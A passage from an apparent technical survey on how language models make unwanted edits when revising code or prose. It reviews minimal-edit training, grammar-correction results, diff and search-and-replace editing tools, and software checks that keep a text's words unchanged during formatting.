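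The plain prompt may have made the problem look slightly worse than it is. Its instruction was to "complete" functions that were already complete apart from the bug, which could have encouraged the models to add things.

Stricter wording worked better on Qwen3-14B, the one model on which Zhu and colleagues tried several alternatives:

| Instruction | Excess | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.123 | 79.0% |
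| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Stay within a budget of three changed lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The differences in pass rate are small enough to be due to chance, but the line budget cut the excess by 80%. A limit of three lines leaves much less room for interpretation than "as much as possible". "Keep every word in its original order" is similarly definite, so it may work better in a formatting request than "don't change too much".

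### More reasoning and larger models

Reasoning did not reliably reduce over-editing. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 had almost the same excess editing with reasoning as without it, while GPT-5.4 had more with reasoning (0.395) than without (0.327). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly better with reasoning, but DeepSeek did slightly worse with it when the prompt also asked the model to keep the original code.

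Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of model size using Qwen coding models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally fixed more bugs, but excess editing rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. A more capable model can generate more improvements, but it still has to identify those the user didn't ask for.

### Training on small repairs

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to make smaller edits. They compared four methods:

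- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to reproduce the known repairs.
- **Rejection-sampled fine-tuning** had the model try each repair eight times, then trained it on the three smallest edits that passed the tests.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trained the model to prefer the smallest of its passing edits to the largest.
- **Reinforcement learning** had the model try each repair 16 times, scored every attempt and made the better ones more likely.

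They tested each version on the types of bug it had seen in training and on 20 new types. They also gave each version a separate test of general programming, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Bugs fixed, seen types | Bugs fixed, new types | Excess, new types | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
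| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked very well on the types of bug seen in training but poorly on new ones. The model seems to have learned to reverse particular kinds of bug rather than to leave working code alone. It did very little excess editing on new types, but that measure covers only the minority of bugs it fixed. Reinforcement learning made much smaller edits than the other two methods while fixing about as many bugs of new types, and it did not harm general programming ability.

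The reward for reinforcement learning was simple. An attempt that failed the tests scored −0.2, and one that passed scored:

reward = 0.1 − excess

A minimal repair therefore scored 0.1, and a working repair with an excess of 0.05 scored 0.05. A working repair with an excess of 0.3 scored −0.2, the same as a failed repair, and one with a larger excess scored even lower. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing the tests, its excess was 0.189, compared with 0.050 with the penalty for excess, and it fixed slightly fewer bugs.

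The main comparison doesn't include the untrained model, but a repeat with one bug per function does. In that repeat, reinforcement learning reduced the excess from 0.089 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged, at about 75%. The trained model also made smaller edits to code with real Java bugs, although it had trained only on artificial Python bugs. It fixed just 7% of the Java bugs, about the same as before training, so the Java result is encouraging but rather thin evidence.

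Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same result by training only a small set of added weights. They conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference rather than a new skill. If so, models over-edit code more from habit than because they can't reproduce the original.

### Rewarding human-like edits to prose

Most prose has no known minimal edit to compare a model's edit against. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) dealt with this by rewarding edits that resemble human ones.

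They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make online arguments more appropriate for a discussion, for instance by removing insults or clarifying the reasoning. The model returned a list of separate edits, each with a passage and its replacement. An edit counted as human-like if it passed three automatic checks:

- The edited sentence stayed close in meaning to the original.
- The edit did not make the sentence less fluent.
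- The pattern of kept, deleted, added and replaced words was typical of human editing. An edit that replaced a long passage to change one word in it could fail, although even the untrained model's edits passed this check 93% of the time.

The checks drew mainly on about 173,000 human edits to Wikipedia, research papers and news articles. The reward combined the share of edits that passed with a score for how appropriate the argument was with only the passing edits applied. An edit that made an argument politer but failed a check therefore did not raise the reward.

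The next table shows results for 225 arguments. The similarity score compares each edited argument with the original, and a score of 1 means they match.

| Model | Human-like edits | Similarity to original | Arguments made appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 54.3% | 0.71 | 40.4% |
| Trained only to make arguments appropriate | 31.6% | 0.33 | 89.8% |
| Trained on both rewards | 66.9% | 0.74 | 42.2% |
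| GPT-5, prompted | 61.8% | 0.63 | 61.8% |

A model trained only for the result fixed nearly every argument by rewriting most of it. Adding the reward for individual edits prevented this, but the model then fixed fewer than half. Some arguments may need substantial rewriting, since a sentence that consists of an insult has little to preserve.

The improvement over the untrained model is also smaller than it looks, because Ziegenbein and colleagues graded the edits with the same checks they used for training. When three people rated 200 edits, the trained model averaged 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the untrained one 4.42. Of the four qualities they rated, only fluency was significantly better after training.

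Small edits can also add up to a large one. After 11 rounds of editing, the share of arguments made appropriate had risen by 24 percentage points, but similarity to the original had fallen by 0.24. Raters who compared versions for overall quality still ranked the 11-round version first 82% of the time. If a company used those rankings as the reward, the model would probably lose the restraint it had learned from the first reward.

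### Grammar systems trained to leave text alone

The simplest way to teach a model to edit less is to train it on sentences that need no correction. Developers often trained older grammar systems only on sentences with errors, because those systems tended to miss mistakes. Large language models tend to correct too much, so in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch and colleagues put the correct sentences back into the training data and then added more.

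They turned each training example into two. One pair showed "Alice have a cat" becoming "Alice has a cat", and the other showed "Alice has a cat" staying as it was. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Training examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| With the datasets' own correct sentences | 69.0% | 57.1% |
| With extra correct sentences as well | 71.4% | 53.4% |

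Adding the datasets' own correct sentences raised precision by eight points and lowered recall only slightly. Adding extra correct sentences raised precision less and lowered recall more. Staruch and colleagues also tried using only correct sentences in the final stage of training, with smaller adjustments to the model at that stage. The size of those adjustments controlled how cautious the model became.

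Uluslu and colleagues used this specialised system on their learner essays. Its versions of the essays had a word error rate of 9.7% against the expert's minimal corrections, compared with 26.3% for gpt-4o-mini. The comparison somewhat favours the specialised system because it was trained on texts written on the same practice website, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training helped a great deal.

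Goto and colleagues' method in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* requires no training. It compares several corrections of a sentence and keeps only the edits that recur. With eight corrections per sentence, this raised Gemma 2 9B's precision on web pages with few errors from 29% to 41% and lowered its recall from 64% to 52%. Before this filtering, about 70% of the model's edits on these pages matched none of the annotators' edits, which is worrying for anyone who wants to format a finished document.

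### Telling a model to preserve prose

In grammar correction, a prompt for minimal edits made models more precise but also made them miss more errors. Karpo and Chernodub found that adding eight examples helped six of their seven models catch some of the missed errors. Also adding a list of 25 permitted types of correction helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but made the other five slightly worse.

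A prompt tuned for one model may not suit another. Karpo and Chernodub tuned a prompt for Gemini 3 Flash and raised its precision from 56% to 65%. With the same prompt, Qwen3-8B found 7% of the errors, down from 30%. Larger batches explain part of that drop, but Qwen3-8B still found 21% with batches of the same size and a prompt tuned for Claude.

*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) tested a broader instruction. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each edited 300 personal stories. One prompt asked them to improve the story while preserving its meaning, and another to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

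Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the number of commas. The average change fell by 32% with the second prompt, from 1.11 to 0.76 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.8 large. Most features still moved in the same direction. The instruction reduced additions more than removals. It roughly halved the increase in emotional words but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only about 10% to 15%.

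With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 changed "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken" in a story about a break-up. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more contractions than the writers had. They seem to have imitated an informal voice instead of keeping the writers' own words.

These models had conflicting instructions, because it is hard to improve a story without affecting its voice. While preparing their training data, Staruch and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a task much closer to a formatting-only request. They asked it only to remove extra spaces around punctuation in the corrected sentences. It changed more than the spacing in 6% to 8% of sentences.

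Staruch and colleagues checked 284 of the changed sentences from each of three datasets. Between 72% and 81% of the changes corrected mistakes that the annotators had missed, such as "partyies" or a repeated "and", but 10% to 13% either left a mistake unfixed or introduced a new one. Even the corrections would be unwelcome to someone preparing quotations for a court filing, though they might help someone preparing a school newsletter.

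None of these results shows how well "do not change anything else" works in a formatting request. The prompts for paragraph breaks and Persian punctuation included such an instruction, but neither study tested the same prompt without it, so the instruction might have prevented most changes or hardly any.

### From code to formatting

The results on code apply only partly to formatting text. A planted bug is a reason to suspect that the surrounding code is also faulty, and many of the unnecessary edits were safety checks, which have no obvious equivalent in a list of bullet points. The amount of unnecessary editing in code is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant would reword a report.

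Code also has tests and a known repair, while a sentence usually has several good corrections. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, trained GPT-4o on human corrections and examined 1,730 of its edits that differed from the reference. Two language models judged the edits, and people settled the disagreements. GPT-4o's edit was judged better in 36% of cases, the reference was judged better in 26%, and the two were judged equally valid in 38%.

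Those judgements were about quality, so some of the preferred edits may have gone beyond a minimal correction. Even so, a reward based on one reference would often penalize a good edit.

A formatting-only request avoids this difficulty because, although many layouts may be acceptable, only one sequence of words is correct, and software can check for it. Developers could therefore reward a model for keeping the words without collecting human corrections. Simple rule-based rewards are already used for related tasks. *VAA-CSEC* (2026), a paper on correcting Chinese, describes earlier work that used them in reinforcement learning for grammar correction.

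The reward that worked for code would need one important change. In the patient example, the faulty list is 11 edits away from the original's 19 words, so its excess is 0.58 and its reward is −0.48. That is well below the reward for a failure, which is suitably harsh. But if an assistant dropped only "We think" from a report of 1,000 words, the excess would be 0.002 and the reward 0.098, almost that of a perfect result, even though a judgement would now read as a finding.

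For formatting, a safer reward would treat any changed word as a failure unless the request allows the change. It would also have to check the layout, because a model could otherwise get the full reward by returning the text untouched. Training could begin with short passages, where a model would get every word right often enough to learn from its successes.

Developers would also need to test the model on kinds of formatting it had not seen in training. A model trained only on paragraph breaks and bullet points might keep every word in those tasks but still reword a paragraph when asked to turn it into a table.

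## Do edits made as diffs protect the rest of the document?

Instructions and training only make unnecessary edits less likely. A diff can prevent them altogether outside the edited passages, but only if the software puts each edit in the right place. The diff doesn't protect the text inside those passages.

### The cost of repeated regeneration

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits when a language model regenerates it each time. The paper's benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, music notation, recipes and Python code. It has 310 sets of materials, each based on real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

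To check a complex edit, researchers usually need a correct answer to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by giving every edit an inverse. In one task, a model had to split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new conversation, it then had to merge those files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document. For an original *s*, an edit *E* and its inverse *E*⁻¹, the score was:

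score = similarity(*s*, *E*⁻¹(*E*(*s*)))

Software calculated the similarity by breaking each document into its parts. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each counted for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g would lower the score a lot, but writing the amount as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients would not.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. The table shows the average scores of the three best models and GPT-4o, an older model.

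| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Newer models appear to have no published scores. They would probably do better, since the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are only 16 months apart.

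A few round trips that each lost at least ten points caused about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

These figures overstate the risk of an ordinary formatting request. They combine copying errors with mistakes in the edits, and most of the edits were much harder than adding bullet points. For GPT-5.2, splitting, merging or classifying content was harder than making local changes to the text. Each model also received several irrelevant documents, and GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5% to 77.8% without them.

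However, the scoring ignored many differences that matter when the wording should stay the same. Microsoft Research's May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, explained that the scores reflect changes in meaning rather than style. A model could therefore replace "dropped out" with "withdrew" without losing points.

### How a targeted edit works

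In a search-and-replace edit, the model writes the passage to find and its replacement. According to *Text editor tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a tool that lets Claude edit files, the passage to find must match the file exactly, including spaces, and occur only once. If it occurs more than once, Claude gets an error message with instructions to provide more context. If it doesn't occur at all, the instructions are to check the text and try again.

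Claude only proposes the replacement. The developer's software carries it out, so the developer has to enforce the rule about a single match. Anthropic's sample code does this by counting the matches before it changes anything.

Two such edits would turn the patient-trial example into a list:

```
Find:          The trial
Replace with:  - The trial

Find:          weeks. We think
Replace with:  weeks.
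               - We think
```

The model retypes only five of the 19 original words, and the software leaves the other 14 unchanged. A typing error in a "Find" passage would almost always make the edit fail, leaving the text as it was. An error in a "Replace with" passage would be inserted into the document. If the model left "We think" out of the second replacement, the software would apply the edit and the hedge would disappear.

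Retyping fewer words still greatly reduces the risk. The model in the earlier illustration, which copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time, would reproduce a 1,000-token text without error 37% of the time. If it instead added ten paragraph breaks and retyped six tokens around each one, it would copy all 60 tokens correctly 94% of the time.

OpenAI's apply_patch tool lets a model request to create, update or delete a file, and the developer's software makes the change. Updates use a diff format called V4A. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, a V4A update contains the lines to add, the lines to delete and some unchanged lines around them that show where the edit belongs. According to *The V4A Diff Format* (2026), the software then reports whether the patch succeeded, and the model can send another if it failed.

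A unified diff, the format programmers have long used, also gives line numbers. If the patient example is a single line of a file, its diff would be:

```
@@ -1 +1,2 @@
-The trial ran for six weeks. We think 14 of the 20 patients improved, but two dropped out early.
+- The trial ran for six weeks.
+- We think 14 of the 20 patients improved, but two dropped out early.
```

The first line means that line 1 becomes two lines. The format replaces whole lines, so the model has to retype all 19 words. Lines of code are usually short, but many programs store a paragraph of prose as one long line. A unified diff that adds bullets to such a paragraph protects its wording no better than regenerating the paragraph does.

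Other edits locate the change by line number alone, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". Anthropic's tool has an insert command of this type, which adds new text after a given line. It suits headings well because the model can add one without retyping any existing text.

### Edits in the wrong place

A failed edit wastes time but leaves the document intact, so it does less harm than an edit made in the wrong place, especially one the software reports as successful. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how often edits land in the wrong place, using 640 edits to real Python files. Software wrote the edits, so they were all correct to begin with. Althoubi then simulated changes to the file after an agent had read it but before its edit arrived, such as a line added above the target or a change in indentation.

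| How the software found the place | Edit applied correctly | Edit applied wrongly, with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Search text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate search text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

In the remaining cases, the edit failed without changing the file. Edits that used exact search text had a low success rate because the test was hard, since all of them worked when the file had not changed.

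The result for line numbers is a serious problem for formatting. If an assistant adds a heading at the top of a report, every later line moves down, and any edit based on the old numbers lands in the wrong place. The assistant can avoid this by reading the new line numbers after each edit or by editing from the end of the document to the beginning.

Approximate matching put 39.3% of changes in the wrong place when one set of changes covered several places, though it looks like a good compromise for a single edit. Exact matching was safe only because the software rejected any search text that matched more than one place. When Althoubi had the software use the first match instead, about 2% of the edits went wrong.

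Search text that is too short is a common reason for refusal. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested search-and-replace edits in the style of Aider, a coding tool, using software to write correct edits. Of 97 edits, 11 failed, all because the search text appeared more than once. A contract that repeats "the Supplier shall" in every clause would cause the same problem. Longer search text solves it, but the model then has to retype more of the original.

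Models add errors of their own. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Davineni (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash to make 83 changes to configuration files, with five attempts at each change. Each change affected a single value, such as the number of copies of a program to run. Davineni then applied Sonnet 5's 415 unified diffs in several ways.

Software that required an exact fit accepted only 2.7% of the diffs. Most of the rejected diffs had the right text but the wrong line numbers. When the software ignored the line numbers and looked for a unique match to the text, it applied 67.5% correctly and none wrongly. GNU patch, a widely used tool that tolerates small mismatches, applied 96.4%, but 14% of those edits produced the wrong result without an error message.

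In Althoubi's test, the same tool never put an edit in the wrong place, probably because software wrote the diffs, so their context was accurate. Also, about 80 of Davineni's 83 changes were in one long file that described many similar services, where the tool could easily match an edit to the wrong lines.

The stronger model, Sonnet 5, did better when it regenerated the whole file than when it wrote diffs. It rewrote the file, which was about 9,300 tokens long, correctly 97.6% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so only 2.4% of the time and changed something unrelated in all the other cases. For six of the 83 changes, Sonnet 5 got the file right on some attempts and damaged it on others. Davineni did not test search-and-replace edits, which would have avoided the wrong line numbers.

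In the most reliable method in this test, software took a setting's name and new value from the input, then found the old value and replaced it. This method got all 415 edits correct without asking the model to write any part of the file. It works for configuration files because every setting has a name, but a sentence in a report usually doesn't have one.

A Word document (.docx) is a compressed folder of files written in XML, a markup language. In the test by Ding and colleagues, some agents edited the XML directly. Even when the edit looked correct, the software that saved the XML could rename labels that other parts of the document still referred to. Word might then refuse to open the file or silently discard the changes.

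### Choosing between an edit and a rewrite

Diffs can also make the edits themselves worse. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, to return edits in different formats. They then compared how many programming tasks each version solved, averaged over five tests.

| Format of the edit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
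| Whole program | 57.1% |
| Unified diff, with numbered lines in the input | 37.7% |
| Diff located by the surrounding text | 54.4% |
| Whole functions | 57.3% |
| Whole functions or whole program, chosen by the model | 58.0% |

Cheng and colleagues say unified diffs gave poor results because models are bad at producing exact line numbers and, having learned mostly from complete, well-formed code, find disconnected fragments unnatural to write. Replacing a whole function at a time removed the disadvantage.

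The equivalent in prose might be to replace a whole sentence or paragraph. This would probably be easier for a model than editing fragments, but it would also give the model more words it could change by mistake. Formatting should leave the words the same, so the smallest workable edit seems better, even if it fails more often.

The last row of the table is AdaEdit, a method that teaches a model when to use a diff and when to rewrite everything. For each training example, Cheng and colleagues counted the tokens in the diff and in the full program, then used the shorter one as the correct answer. The trained model chose the shorter format more than 90% of the time and reduced the cost of editing long programs by over 30%. Stronger models that were given only a few examples in the prompt chose poorly.

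AdaEdit was designed to save tokens, though, and the shortest output is not always the least likely to introduce unwanted changes. If a user wants every line of a long list restyled, the edits could take more tokens than a new copy of the list. A model trained this way would then regenerate the list and could change any word in it. A developer who cared more about scope could train the model to choose the format that requires retyping the fewest original words.

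Models sometimes write out the changed part and put an informal placeholder where the rest should go, instead of producing a diff or the full document. Ordinary software can't apply such an edit reliably. A second model could merge it into the original, but if that model writes out the full document, it can reword passages the first model left alone.

### Why tools did not help in DELEGATE-52

Laban and colleagues repeated their experiment, giving four models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python programs. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about six points on average.

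| Model | Score without tools | Score with tools | Edits made only by writing files | Edits made only by running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% | 47% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% | 81% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% | 75% | 10% |

The scores are for the end of 20 interactions. The remaining edits mostly combined the two methods.

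This is weak evidence against diffs, because the models had no search-and-replace tool. To change one sentence, a model had to regenerate the whole file or write a program to make the change. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 usually regenerated the file, so for them the experiment mostly compared two ways of regenerating it.

Laban and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores. First, the models called tools about 8 to 12 times per task and read two to five times as many tokens, and models tend to be less accurate on long inputs. Second, the benchmark leaves out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Many formatting jobs are tasks of this kind. A program can put a bullet in front of every line without changing a word, so code might help much more with formatting than it did here.

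The models with tools had an advantage because they could leave irrelevant documents unopened. They opened about a fifth or fewer of those documents and still did worse, which suggests that the extra steps caused problems.

Laban and colleagues describe their set-up as basic. In a follow-up, Microsoft Research added that the set-up doesn't represent commercial systems, which it said can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, but the follow-up includes no measurements of such systems, and Microsoft has an interest in how people judge them.

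### Targeted edits to manuscripts

The test closest to ordinary prose is in *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026), which describes a tool for revising AI-drafted research papers written in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting. The model sees the text with numbered lines and may replace one range of up to 40 lines. The software keeps the edit only if the paper still typesets and every citation and experimental result matches a record. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

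Yang planted eight kinds of fault, such as a false citation or a wrong number, in 24 short articles. In the first experiment, scripts repaired the faults. The script that rewrote a larger block also changed "12 layers" to "16 layers" in an unrelated sentence in all 192 cases, while the targeted edits never did. But Yang wrote the script to make that change, so the result shows only that targeted edits can prevent such damage, not how often a model would cause it.

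In the second experiment, Yang asked Qwen3.7-Plus to write the edits, and 75% of them followed the tool's rules. The other 48 all failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the tool did not allow. Such a failure is harmless in itself, but in actual use the tool then has the model rewrite the whole section, which puts all the surrounding text at risk.

Telling the model to turn the unwanted line into a hidden comment made every edit acceptable, but the share of accepted edits that fully fixed the fault fell from about 94% to 85%, partly because a hidden line is still in the file.

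Of the 144 edits the tool accepted before this change, about eight did not preserve the unrelated sentence about the 12 layers. The software replaces only the lines the model selects, so the model must have included that sentence in its edit. The automatic checks missed this because they covered citations and numbers, not wording.

### Editing with a cursor

A model can avoid retyping the original if it edits with a cursor, as a person does in a word processor. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models to do this. At each step, the model chooses one of four actions: insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to the left of the cursor, or stop. Ordinary software then applies the action to the text. Each cursor move covers a power of two, from 1 to 512 tokens, and the model combines moves to cover other distances.

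For editing, the cursor starts at the end of the text and the model works backwards. If each word in the patient example counts as one token together with its punctuation, the model could make the list in eight actions:

1. Move back 8, 4 and 1 tokens, to just before "We think".
2. Insert a line break and a bullet.
3. Move back 8 tokens, to the start of the text.
4. Insert a bullet.
5. Stop.

A model that rewrote the text would have to produce all 19 words as well as the bullets and the line break. With the cursor, every original word stays in place unless the model deletes it. Because the model works backwards, each edit also leaves the text it has yet to reach in the same position.

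Diab compared the editing version, Reviser-Edit, with a model of the same size that rewrote the whole text. Diab trained both on the same examples, although they started from different earlier models. On a set of instructions to correct grammar, paraphrase or make the wording neutral, Reviser-Edit scored 7.2 points higher at 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher at 300 million. The score, SARI, compares the words a model adds, deletes and keeps with those in a reference edit. Reviser-Edit also needed about a third as many steps.

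However, the rewriting model was better at correcting grammar and at leaving correct text alone. This is surprising because Reviser-Edit could leave a text unchanged with a single action, while the rewriting model had to copy every token. It suggests that a model doesn't learn when to leave text alone just because doing so is easy. Both models were tiny by current standards, and Diab did not test formatting requests, so a larger model trained for formatting might do much better.

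### What a diff guarantees

Suppose a document consists of three passages, *A*, *B* and *C*, and an edit replaces *B* with *B*′:

*A* + *B* + *C* → *A* + *B*′ + *C*

The software copies *A* and *C* directly from the original, so their wording can't change. This is true even with a weak model, as long as the software finds the right *B* and saves the file correctly. When a user wants one table restyled in a 50-page report, this protects the rest of the report much better than telling the model to leave it alone.

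The method doesn't limit what *B*′ can contain, though. In the patient example, the model could replace "We think 14" with "14", and the edit would succeed because the search text is unique. The method also doesn't limit the size of *B* or the number of edits. A model could select the entire document as *B*, which would amount to regenerating it, or make 50 small edits when the user wanted two.

This may be part of why the agents in Ding and colleagues' test sometimes changed other parts of a Word document, even though they could edit the file directly.

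A diff does make these changes easier to find, because it lists every passage the model replaced. A user can review that list before accepting the edit. For a formatting-only request, software can also compare the words in *B* and *B*′ and reject the edit if the words differ.

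## How can software guarantee that the words stay the same?

A language model can make mistakes when it retypes text, so any guarantee has to come from ordinary software. The software can compare the words before and after an edit and reject the edit if they differ, or it can copy the words itself and let the model choose only the layout. Both approaches protect the words inside the edited passages, which a diff does not.

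### Comparing the words

A strip-and-compare check has three steps:

1. Remove the markup that the request allows, such as bullet symbols, from both texts.
2. Split what remains into words at every space or line break, so that differences in spacing no longer count.
3. Accept the output only if both lists contain the same words in the same order.

For simple Markdown, this takes a few lines of Python:

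```
import re

def words(text):
    text = re.sub(r"(?m)^\s*([-*]|#+)\s+", "", text)  # bullets, heading marks
    text = text.replace("**", "")                     # bold
    return text.split()

accept = words(original) == words(output)
```

The original trial report has 19 words. The table shows the check's results for the two lists from the patient example and for a third list that drops only "We think".

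| Output | Words left | First difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List within scope | 19 | None | Accept |
| Faulty list | 14 | Word 1 is "Trial", not "The" | Reject |
| List without "We think" | 17 | Word 7 is "14", not "We" | Reject |

A single omission fails the check just as a complete rewrite does, however long the document is.

The developer still has to decide which differences to ignore. Someone who asks for bullets may not mind losing the full stop at the end of each one, but this code would reject the list because "weeks." and "weeks" don't match. Ignoring all punctuation would fix that, but "1.5 mg" would then match "15 mg". It is safer to allow only a missing full stop at the end of a bullet and a new capital at the start. Splitting the text at spaces, rather than deleting them, keeps "now here" from matching "nowhere".

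Removing markup can also hide a change. The code deletes every pair of asterisks because Markdown uses them for bold, but in Python 2\*\*10 means 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. If a model changed it to 210, the check would miss the change. A Markdown parser would avoid this by removing asterisks only where they mark bold text.

Rejecting an output protects the wording but leaves the user without a formatted text. In Retkowski and Waibel's test of paragraph breaks, a check that allowed only spacing to change would have rejected the output for 11% to 20% of the talks. Repeating the request would have produced the same text, because those models always picked the most probable token. With random sampling, a second attempt might succeed, especially if the new request identifies the first word that differed.

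In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, Štulc and Drchal (2026) used the same kind of comparison to test whether open models could repeat a text while adding tags around certain passages, such as people's names. In their main comparison, 34.6% of the outputs failed. On legal passages, the smallest model failed 99% of the time without step-by-step reasoning, and its outputs averaged only 32 tokens.

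### Moving the layout onto the original

A rejected output may still have a sensible layout. Software can find where the model put breaks, insert them at the same places in the original and discard the model's wording.

*Improved Long-Form Spoken Language Translation with Large Language Models* (McCarthy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this method to split speech transcripts into sentences before translation. The software matched the model's output to the transcript by edit distance. The table used to calculate edit distance also provides the match, because tracing the path with the fewest edits back from the bottom right corner shows which words the model kept, replaced, added or dropped.

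For the faulty list in the patient example, the parts of the match around the two breaks look like this:

| Original | Model's output |
|---|---|
| weeks. | weeks, then a break |
| We | (dropped) |
| think | (dropped) |
| 14 | 14 |
| … | … |
| improved, | showed |
| but | improvement, then a break |
| two | Two |

If the software puts each break after the original word that matches the last word before it, the result is:

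> - The trial ran for six weeks.
> - We think 14 of the 20 patients improved, but
> - two dropped out early.

The text again contains "We think" and all the other original words. But the second bullet now ends with "but", because the model had reworded the text around that break. The software could prevent this by allowing breaks only at the ends of sentences, which would remove the second break and produce the two-bullet version.

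Dropped words also make the position of a break ambiguous. If the software had put the first break before the next matching word, "14", instead of after "weeks", "We think" would have ended up in the first bullet. The method also can't track a sentence the model has moved. It keeps the original order, which is what the user wants, but it may put nearby breaks in odd places.

McCarthy and colleagues' models rarely changed the words, even without this help. The researchers had trained them for the task and gave them about 40 words at a time, with a few words of context on each side. The smaller model kept the words intact in 643 of 647 outputs and the larger one in 646. Moving the models' sentence breaks into the original text raised both to 100%. A second method, which prevented the smaller model from writing anything except the input words and sentence breaks, also brought that model to 100%.

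The two methods placed the breaks equally well, but only four of the smaller model's outputs had the wrong words, so this test could hardly have shown a difference between them. It gives little idea of how well the first method works on heavily rewritten text.

The method takes more computation than a simple check because the model still has to write out the whole document. The matching itself is quick. For two 1,000-word texts, the computer fills in a table of about a million cells.

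### Letting the model choose only the breaks

In constrained decoding, software forbids every token that would break a set rule. Retkowski and Waibel used it to restrict a model to one choice at the end of each sentence: continue the paragraph or start a new one. It works as follows:

1. Software splits the original into sentences and copies the first one to the output.
2. It removes the punctuation mark at the end of that sentence. It then gives the model the instructions, the whole original and the output so far.
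3. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software looks at only two kinds: the mark it removed, which means "continue", and a mark followed by a blank line, which means "break".
4. The software adds the more probable option, copies the next sentence from the original and repeats the process.

The software removes the punctuation mark because Llama 3 has single tokens that combine a mark with a blank line. The model could not choose one of these tokens if the mark were already in place. Gemma 3 has a separate token for the blank line, so the software can leave the mark in place and compare a blank line with the first token of the next sentence.

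If *x* is everything the model has read, *p* is the original mark and *N* is the set of break tokens, the software starts a new paragraph when:

max P(*t* | *x*) over all *t* in *N* > P(*p* | *x*)

In the patient example, suppose that after "six weeks" the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a full stop and 0.6 to a full stop followed by a blank line. The software inserts the break and copies "We think 14 of the 20 patients improved" from the original. Because the software copies these words, the model can't drop the hedge by starting the sentence with "14" instead of "We".

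The rule, as Retkowski and Waibel describe it, has a small gap. Because the set *N* contains different punctuation marks, a model could end a paragraph with an exclamation mark where the original had a full stop. This did not happen in their test, and a developer could rule it out by allowing only the original mark.

The method is also efficient. The average talk has 113 sentences, so the model makes about 113 choices instead of generating thousands of tokens. It still has to read the sentences the software copies, but it can process all the tokens in a sentence at once.

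To measure the quality of the paragraphs, Retkowski and Waibel compared the breaks with those in the published transcripts, using a score that counts missed and unnecessary breaks equally. They also asked people to rate the paragraphs from 1 to 5.

| Paragraphs | Agreement with published breaks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random breaks | 17.1% | 2.88 |
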